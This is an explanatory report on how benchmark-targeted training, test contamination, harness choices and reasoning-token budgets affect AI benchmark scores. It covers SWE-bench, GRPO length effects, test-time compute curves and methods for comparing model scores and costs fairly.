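# Benchmark-targeted training and how well AI benchmark scores predict real work

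## What a benchmark score measures and how training can change it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. A model may have to answer exam questions, repair a computer program or run errands on a mock shopping website, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Companies publish these scores when they announce new models, and Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) notes that other companies use them to decide which tools to buy. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act also makes benchmarks part of how regulators decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

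Benchmarks also influence research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two cases. In 1987, the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a US defence agency's speech recognition benchmark, and the result contributed to a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and funding and researchers returned.

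Because so much depends on benchmark scores, developers have reason to try to raise them. In this report, benchmark-targeted training means choosing training data, rewards or a version of the model in order to raise a score. This can make the model better at real work, but sometimes it only makes the model better at the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that models often do better in tests before release than in practical use.

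### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which word fragment, or token, is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Most companies keep the details secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens, which the team selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A shorter stage on long documents came last. These stages produce a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is poor at doing what a user asks.

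Midtraining increased the amount of text the smaller Olmo 3 model had seen by less than 2%. Its average on a group of mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8, while its average on a group of general question-answering tests rose only from 68.5 to 71.3. A small amount of well-chosen text can evidently raise some scores a lot. The rise alone doesn't show whether the model learned mathematics or learned those particular tests.

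Developers next fine-tune the model on requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce similar responses. Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other.

The last stage of training for many recent models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at each problem; NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) made sixteen during training. An automatic check marks each attempt, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or by running a program. Training then adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback relied on a second model trained to predict what people would prefer. RLVR replaces that model with a fixed rule, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. *What Broke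 & Why* (2026) points out that RLVR reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. RLVR is an important step in producing reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long working before they answer.

Test questions can get into the training material at any of these stages, which defeats the purpose of the test. As Bean, Kearns and colleagues observe in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the tasks in a benchmark stand for a much larger set that could have been written instead. A teacher who sets twenty sums wants to know whether the pupil can add, but a pupil who has seen the answer sheet can get all twenty right without being able to add. Careful developers take this into account. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model, discounts the model's results on a benchmark of law exams because a small part of that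 benchmark had gone into the reinforcement learning data.

Leaked questions can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which the midtraining data already contained the test. Rewards unrelated to the right answer then raised the score as effectively as correct rewards did. Anyone looking only at the score would have concluded that the rewards had taught the model something.

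### SWE-bench from start to finish

SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, produces a single percentage through an elaborate process. Its material comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a fault in a program or requests a feature by writing a post called an issue. A programmer then submits a change to the code, called a pull request, and often adds tests, which are short programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should.

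To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the model receives the text of an issue, averaging 195 words, and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair, averaging some 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The model must produce a patch (a set of edits) without seeing the tests. The grader, which decides whether an answer counts as correct, applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and must now pass, which shows that the patch fixes the fault. The second group, the regression tests, passed on the old code and must still pass,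 which shows that the patch has broken nothing else that they check. The model resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the fault but fails a regression test gets no credit. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved, and the best model in 2023 scored 1.96%.

One task concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test calls kernS with that expression and checks that it returns the right formula. The benchmark keeps the original human fix, called the gold patch, as its reference solution, but any patch that passes the tests is accepted.

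Some of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with the benchmark's creators to select a better subset. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly its description lacked necessary information and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either point, or if it had another serious defect, which eliminated 68.3% of the sample. For the final set of 500, OpenAI included as many as possible of the remaining tasks that would take more than an hour and drew the rest at random.

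OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark with the best openly available software around it. The same model resolved 33.2% of the Verified subset. Part of the gain came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if many of the discarded tasks had been close to impossible.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026 because of leaked solutions and faulty tests, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but by July it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

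### Contamination, overfitting and inflation

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing, but two of them name causes and one names an amount.

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers, exact or reworded, are in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues describe a test that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ran in 2023 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 could regularly solve problems rated easy if they had appeared before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the easy problems added later. Most likely, GPT-4 had memorised the earlier problems with their solutions. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because a developer who collects text from the public internet also collects published tests.

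Overfitting to a benchmark means gains on the benchmark that do not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. It can happen without a single leaked question. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the results satisfy them. Suppose that a developer makes twenty versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 70%, and that chance decides the outcome of each task independently. On 500 tasks the twenty scores will scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of about two points:

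√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

On average, the best of the twenty will score close to 74%. If the developer releases that version and reports that score, nearly four points of it will be luck, and the model will score about 70% on 500 new tasks. Bean and colleagues describe a slower form of the same effect, in which a research field keeps the methods that do well on a popular benchmark, so its methods gradually come to suit that benchmark.

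Inflation is the part of a score that would disappear on new, equally hard questions. A fresh test is one whose questions first appeared after collection of the model's training data ended. If a model scores 80% on a published test and 71% on a fresh one of the same difficulty, the inflation is nine percentage points, whatever the cause. Contamination does not always cause much inflation, because the model may have been able to answer the question anyway or may have retained nothing from seeing the answer.

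The general principle here is Goodhart's law, which Eriksson and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One defence is to keep a second measure that isn't used as a target. The Olmo 3 team did this for long documents, using one group of tests to guide its choices and saving another for the finished model, though the two groups overlapped a little.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

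A score can mislead even when it isn't inflated. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. But the model was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the images of collapsed lungs. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance dropped by over 20%. The model would therefore have been of little use to patients whose collapsed lungs had not yet been treated.

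Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to justify tests of traits, such as personality, that can't be observed directly. Reasoning and coding ability can't be observed directly either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic checks. Across models, scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. If five mathematics benchmarks rank models in five different orders, at least some of them are measuring something other than mathematics.

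Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite collection of tasks can stand for "general" ability. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 expert reviewers later examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found that nearly every paper had weaknesses in at least one of four areas, which were the definition of the ability, the choice of tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. Of the papers that defined the ability they were testing, 47.8% used a definition that was open to dispute. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers of the others could not tell whether a model's lead was due to chance. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review,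 and there is no obvious reason to think those are better.

A benchmark's choice of tasks can make its scores misleading even when every question is sound. AIME, an American school mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a good result on AIME therefore does not predict performance on the same mathematics with larger numbers. SWE-bench is more realistic than most benchmarks because its tasks come from real projects, but there are only 12 of these projects, all in Python. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, developers estimated that 196 would take less than fifteen minutes and only 45 more than an hour. A high score is good evidence that a model can make short, well-described repairs to popular Python software, but software engineering includes much other work.

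Because task length matters so much, some evaluators report a time horizon instead of a percentage. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, gives the best systems a horizon on software tasks of just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Models have since gone far beyond both figures, but the 50% horizon is still too long for someone who needs the work to be right four times in five.

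### What can raise a score

When a new model scores higher than an old one, at least six things may have changed, alone or together.

- The model has more ability. This is what most readers assume, and it is the only explanation that promises better work across the board.
- Training exposed the model to the questions or their answers.
- The model has become familiar with the format. It may have learned how multiple-choice questions work, or how a checker wants its answers laid out; 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed demand output formats that can themselves be hard for models. *OLMo-Detect* describes RLVR data that includes the official practice questions of two mathematics benchmarks. Practice of that sort teaches mathematics and the style of the test at once, and a score does not separate them.
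- The model used more computation. Reasoning models generate many more tokens before answering, which often helps on hard problems and always costs money.
- The harness improved. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which supplies instructions, tools, retries and limits. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.
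- The grader made errors. A lax grader passes wrong answers, while a strict one fails right answers, so a change of grader can move a score in either direction.

More computation and a better harness can improve real work, but only if the user pays for that computation and has that harness. Familiarity with a question format helps only with work that arrives in that format, and almost nobody's work arrives as multiple-choice questions. Exposure to the test questions and lenient grading raise the score without helping with work outside the test.

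Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a firm reads that a new model scored 80% on a benchmark. On new tasks of the same kind, the model might score 72%. With the firm's own harness and a smaller compute budget, the score might fall to 65%, and then to 58% if experienced staff judge the results instead of automatic tests. On the firm's actual tasks, which are longer and less clearly described, it might be 40%. Not every step has to lower the score, and a firm with an excellent harness could see it rise at the second step. The developer has published only the first number, so the firm has to estimate the last one from it.

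## Why reasoning models compute for so long, and how to compare their scores fairly

A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token it produces, so it can do very little if it has to answer a hard problem immediately. Writing out its working first gives it more computation. It also lets the model build on intermediate results, as people do when they work out long multiplication on paper, because each new token depends on all the text before it. The usual measure of how much a model has computed on a question is therefore the number of reasoning tokens, which are the tokens of working it generates before it answers.

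### How training lengthens the working

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest published accounts of how a model comes to write thousands of these tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from a base model with RLVR alone, skipping the usual fine-tuning on example responses. An attempt earned one reward if its final answer was correct and another if the working and the answer were between the right markers. DeepSeek did not score the content of the working.

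Suppose the model makes a slip halfway through a problem. If it continues without fixing the slip, it reaches a wrong answer and gets no accuracy reward. But in a few attempts it happens to write "wait" and redo the step, as people sometimes do in the texts it learned from, and more of these attempts end in the right answer. Training then raises the probability of everything in the successful attempts, including the "wait" and the check that follows it. In the next round, the model checks its work a little more often.

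*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied this kind of training to a range of open models and tracked four such habits: backtracking (identifying an error and revising the method), verification (checking intermediate results), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into smaller steps), and enumeration (going through all the possible cases).

All these habits use tokens, and DeepSeek's reward did not penalize their use. A right answer earned the same reward after 12,000 tokens as after 600. Making a check that rescues one attempt in a hundred therefore raises the average reward, even if it doubles the length of the other ninety-nine. The only limit was the maximum length of an attempt.

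During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average length of its attempts rose steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps, then doubled the limit. Accuracy and length both jumped after the change, which suggests the old limit had been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded.

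Longer reasoning did not help every model. DeepSeek first tried the same training on two much smaller models. Their answers also grew longer but tended to be repetitive, and their AIME results did not improve meaningfully.

It is also unclear how much of the checking was new. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek's base model on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote remarks like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with such remarks were not necessarily more accurate than those without. This may be partly because a model reconsiders more on hard questions, which would hide some of the benefit. Still, writing "wait" is poor evidence that the model has checked anything.

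### How GRPO made wrong answers longer

When a model has made several attempts at a question, training needs a rule for how strongly to encourage or discourage each one. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard earlier method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by comparing each attempt with the average of the group. If the model makes G attempts and attempt i earns reward rᵢ, the advantage of that attempt is:

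Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every attempt has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

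The problem comes from the next step, in which GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. In the example, a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets a penalty of about 0.0012 per token, while a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens gets about 0.00012, a tenth as much. GRPO divides the reward for a right answer in the same way, so short right answers get more encouragement per token. As Liu and colleagues point out, training therefore favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

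They found that dividing by the standard deviation causes a second distortion. If the model gets 8 of 16 attempts right, the standard deviation is 0.5, but if the model gets only 1 or as many as 15 right, the standard deviation is about 0.24. Dividing by the smaller number roughly doubles the weight of questions the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right.

Their correction, which they call Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out both divisions and scales every attempt by the same constant. They tested it by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with each version. Answers grew longer as rewards rose under both versions, but they kept growing after the rise in rewards had slowed only under the original rule. Under the corrected rule, wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. Some of the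 growth in length therefore came with better results, and some was a by-product of the original formula.

This matters beyond DeepSeek because many researchers had taken longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source PPO programs, although it is not in the published PPO formula. Companies that keep their training code secret may have corrected the problem long ago, or never had it.

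### How accuracy rises with computation

Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts attempts, reasoning steps, rounds of checking and calls to outside tools toward this total. A developer can increase any of these without changing the model's weights.

Guo and colleagues measured how many tokens the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, used on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. It solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easier problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. When asked for 1+1, it used fewer than 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% of the same contest problems with an average of 711 tokens.

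More computation brings diminishing returns. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites experiments in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 10 attempts to 20 adds about as many points as going from 100 to 200, which takes ten times as many extra attempts. According to the survey, no universal law has emerged, because the gain depends on the method, the difficulty of the questions and how reliably the answers can be checked.

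*s1* (2025) recommends assessing longer reasoning, as opposed to more attempts, by plotting accuracy against the number of reasoning tokens and measuring the slope. Its own model reached 57% on the 2024 AIME at 7,320 tokens. A method whose slope never fell would eventually reach 100% on any benchmark, but every method the study tried either leveled off or reached a limit, such as the amount of text the model can handle at once.

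A small model with a large compute budget can sometimes beat a much larger model with a small budget. When two published scores differ by a few points and the budgets are unknown, it is hard to tell which model is more capable.

### Voting among several attempts

The simplest way to use several attempts is to let them vote and submit the most common answer. Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and makes five independent attempts. The majority is right if at least three of the five are right, which has this probability:

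10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, taking the majority vote of five independent attempts raises its accuracy on that question to 68%. If it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32%. With 25 attempts, the two figures become about 85% and 15%. Voting makes the model give its usual answer more consistently, even when that answer is wrong.

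On a benchmark, these effects can cancel out. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the benchmark and a 40% chance in the other, its expected score is 50% with either one attempt or a five-way vote, but the vote takes five times as much compute. Voting helps more when wrong answers are scattered, as they often are when the answer is a number. If no two wrong attempts ever agree, a model that is right 40% of the time wins a five-way vote whenever at least two attempts are right, which happens 66% of the time.

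*DeepSeek-R1* reports that on the 2024 AIME, a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while it raised DeepSeek-R1's from 79.8% to 86.7%. Voting helped GPT-4o little because its most common answer to most of the problems was wrong, and more samples could not fix that. DeepSeek-R1's pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, was 90.0%. But pass@64 is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right, as a programmer with good tests often can but a contestant in an exam can't.

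A score based on a vote among several attempts, or on the best of them, cannot be compared fairly with a score based on single attempts. Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is, which matters when testing it on one's own tasks.

### Where more computation stops helping

Past a certain length, more working can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 different token budgets on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions:

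| Token budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 55.6% |
| 16,000 | 53.1% |

The first two doublings each raised the score by nearly seven points, and the third lowered it by almost two. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the drop from the peak amounts to about five questions and could be chance. The study also found a shift in how further working changed answers, which is harder to attribute to chance. Changes from right to wrong were about a quarter as common as changes from wrong to right at 2,000 tokens, but nearly three times as common at 16,000.

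*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses two explanations for the decline. It summarises work by Wu and colleagues, who attribute the decline to errors that accumulate from step to step. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never catches, 100 steps have only a 37% chance of containing no such errors. The paper's own explanation is a limit on how much earlier text the model can attend to. Either would produce a curve that rises and then falls, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that many experiments have found curves of this shape.

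*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) examined six models on four groups of benchmarks by asking for an answer at successive points in their reasoning. The models used 8,281 reasoning tokens on average. Depending on the model, between 41% and 74% of the reasoning came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 points below that peak. These figures probably overstate the benefit of stopping earlier, because the researchers located each peak afterwards and the highest of many noisy measurements is always partly luck, like the best of the twenty model versions in the earlier example. Most of the later steps changed nothing, so the extra reasoning was mostly unnecessary rather than harmful.

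Wang and colleagues, cited in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought far more often. They called this "underthinking" because the models dropped each line too early. Comparisons like this can't show that length causes errors, because hard questions produce both long workings and wrong answers.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the cause. In their simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probabilities, and is then asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In one set of trials, they controlled the length of the model's reasoning by asking for more or less of it. In another, they did not specify a length, ran each question five times, and ranked the attempts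 from shortest to longest reasoning.

Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no working, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the working grew. This happened both when the model set its own length and when the researchers asked for longer working, so the extra length itself probably caused the drop. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its working grew, but only when it set its own length. Those attempts may have run long because they had already gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable, and it did better with more working when the distractions were pieces of program code.

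Models failed differently on other tasks. When they had to predict grades, reasoning for longer made them rely less on sensible assumptions and more on misleading details, though adding a few worked examples to the instructions largely fixed this. When models chose how long to reason about logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, their longer attempts were less accurate.

Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The models they tested date from 2025. The decline still matters to a buyer whose documents contain a lot of irrelevant material, because most benchmarks contain little of it and would not reveal the problem.

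The best limit on reasoning tokens varies with the model and the benchmark. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories in which they had to work out what one character believes about another's beliefs. Qwen3-8B scored higher when limited to 1,500 reasoning tokens than with unlimited reasoning or none. On one benchmark, the best limit was 1,000 tokens for that model and 2,000 for a larger one. On another, the larger model did best with 1,000.

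### Whether long computation is a real ability

There are good reasons to think that computing for longer does more than raise a model's benchmark scores.

The best evidence that R1 did not merely memorise old contests is its score on new questions. DeepSeek tested R1 on a 2025 AIME paper that appeared after the model's training, and it solved 75% of the 15 problems, or just over 11. It had solved 79.8% on the 2024 contest, but the new paper had so few problems that the five-point gap means little. GPT-4o averaged 2 problems on the same 2025 paper, and the average human contestant solved 6.2.

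The advantage doesn't come simply from using more tokens, either. On the 2024 contest problems, Guo and colleagues took a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o attempts at each problem. This used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 did, but GPT-4o's score barely changed. A reasoning model does better because it can correct earlier steps later in its working. People also take longer over hard problems, and the extra time isn't considered cheating. Whether an ability gained on contest mathematics carries over to other fields is a separate question, related to why models' abilities develop unevenly.

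Still, much of the length is wasted. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems for little gain, and that they often write too little on hard ones. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 overthinks simple questions.

Running the same questions at two token limits can show whether a model's longer reasoning is useful. If accuracy falls at the lower limit, the extra tokens were helping; otherwise, the user was paying for tokens that didn't improve accuracy. The result will differ between kinds of task, so someone who mostly needs short summaries should not rely on a result from mathematics.

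### What the computation costs in 2026

Most developers now offer an effort setting, which makes the model use more or fewer reasoning tokens. Settings range from "none" or "low" to "max", and each produces a different score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and reports the average cost per task. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at its low setting and $3.26 at its highest.

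Models with equal scores can differ a great deal in cost, as Artificial Analysis found when it updated the index that month:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 53 | $7.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 42 | $1.40 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 38 | $0.18 |

GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own machines), matched GPT-5.6 Terra at less than a fifth of the cost. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was cheaper still. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it scored 50 on the index at about $0.028 per task, while every model that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3. That score comes from a version of the index with different benchmarks, so it does not mean DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks just behind Claude Fable 5.1.

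Much of the cost difference between the top models comes from how much they write. Astra produced 27,000 tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 produced 78,000. At OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens, Astra's output cost $1.35 per task, about 41% of its $3.26 total. Most of the rest is presumably the cost of input, since a model working through a long task has to repeatedly reread its instructions, files and earlier steps.

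Using fewer tokens is not always better. On a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also rated about 45 points lower on the Elo scale, which derives ratings from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis reports both results but does not claim that taking fewer turns caused the lower rating.

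List prices are a poor guide to what reasoning models cost to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight leading reasoning models on twelve kinds of task and found that in 32% of pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its actual cost was 38% higher. On the same question, one model might use ten times as many reasoning tokens as another. Even a single model could use 9.7 times as many in one run as in the next, so a cost estimate from a handful of runs is unreliable.

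Cost figures also go out of date quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 per year. Comparing one model's cost in January with another's in July will therefore favour the July model even if nothing else has changed.

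Token counts can also make a model look efficient when it isn't, because some models do more computation per token. In November 2026, Willison noted two new models, GLM 5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini, that run some of their layers several times for each token. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times. Cost and time are therefore safer measures than token counts.

The harness can matter more than the effort setting. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The costs are for the whole test, rounded to the nearest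 thousand dollars.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% for $48,000 | 98.4% for $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% for $37,000 | 98.4% for $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |

The effort setting changes the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly matters in the Provider Adapter harness. Higher effort also usually cost less, presumably because a model that plans well finishes a game in fewer moves. Someone who saw only the Standard results would conclude that the model fails more than a third of these games, while someone who saw only the Provider Adapter results would think it had mastered them. Both scores are valid, and ARC Prize now publishes both.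 It explains that the Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

### A procedure for comparing two scores

1. Write down the conditions behind each score: the effort setting, the token limit, the number of attempts, the tools and the harness. If a developer has not published one of these, look for an outside organisation that tested both models itself.

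2. Match the effort settings by cost or time. The labels are no help here, because one company's "high" may involve several times as much computation as another's.

3. Check the token limit. An attempt that runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer normally counts as wrong, so a tight limit penalises models that write at length. Ask how many attempts the limit cut off.

4. Use the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among them. Compare single attempts with single attempts, and votes with votes of the same size.

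5. Give both models the same tools. Then compare them twice if possible, once in a common harness and once with each in the harness its developer recommends. A large gap between the two comparisons means that the choice of harness deserves as much attention as the choice of model.

6. Plot score against cost per task, with one line for each model running through its effort settings, and use prices from the same date. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* presents its results like this, and the lines typically level off as effort increases. If one line lies above the other throughout, that model is the better buy for this kind of task. If the lines cross, the choice depends on the budget.

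When one model is more accurate and the other is cheaper, the better choice depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of tasks at $4.00 each and model B on 76% at $0.50 each. If staff spend $20 repairing each failure, a task costs $8.00 on average with A and $5.30 with B. If a failure costs $200, A costs $44.00 per task and B costs $48.50. The two cost the same when a failure costs $87.50. This assumes that someone notices every failure, which is easier with a program that crashes than with a contract that contains a wrong clause.

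Finally, a product may not run at the setting that was tested. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top scores in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* at its two highest settings. The fastest entry, GPT-6 Luna at low effort, still took 0.6 minutes per task. A customer service product that has to reply within seconds cannot use the top-scoring settings, and a vendor who charges a flat monthly fee has a reason to choose a lower setting than the one advertised. The buyer should ask the vendor which setting the product uses and whether that setting can change without notice, then look up the score for it.

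## How training comes to be aimed at benchmarks

A fair comparison of two scores controls for computation, tools and harness, but it can't control for what each developer put into training. Benchmarks influence training in many ways, from unnoticed accidents to deliberately choosing the model version that scores best. Most of these break no rules, and several make the model more useful as well as raising its score.

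### Test questions in web data

Text from the public web includes published tests, and GPT-4 probably learned old Codeforces problems this way. People also copy test questions into code repositories, discuss them on forums and post solutions.

Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions leaked into a model's training data. The model gets 95% of the leaked questions right and 60% of the rest, and the leaked questions are no easier than the others. Its score is:

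0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.67

The model would score 60% on new questions, so the leak inflates its score by seven points, to 67%. This puts it ahead of an uncontaminated model that scores 65%. The inflation equals the share of questions leaked times the gain on those questions, here 0.20 × 0.35. A stronger model that would have got 90% of the questions right without the leak gains only one point from it.

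Careful developers search for test questions and delete them, but they miss some. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 after the institute had filtered it. The reinforcement learning data for one version of the model contained at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic word for word. ZebraLogic is a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reports results. The team has since corrected the error. Outsiders could find it only because the institute publishes its training data, so the finding doesn't show that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than other models.

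### Near-duplicates

Equivalents of test questions can remain in training data after exact copies are deleted, and they are a larger problem. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The Olmo 3 data contains a program that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. The two share no long run of text, but a model that has learned one can solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues call such pairs semantic duplicates and training on them soft contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that fragments of solutions, old discussions and text generated by other models can also lead a model to the answer after a filter has removed the question.

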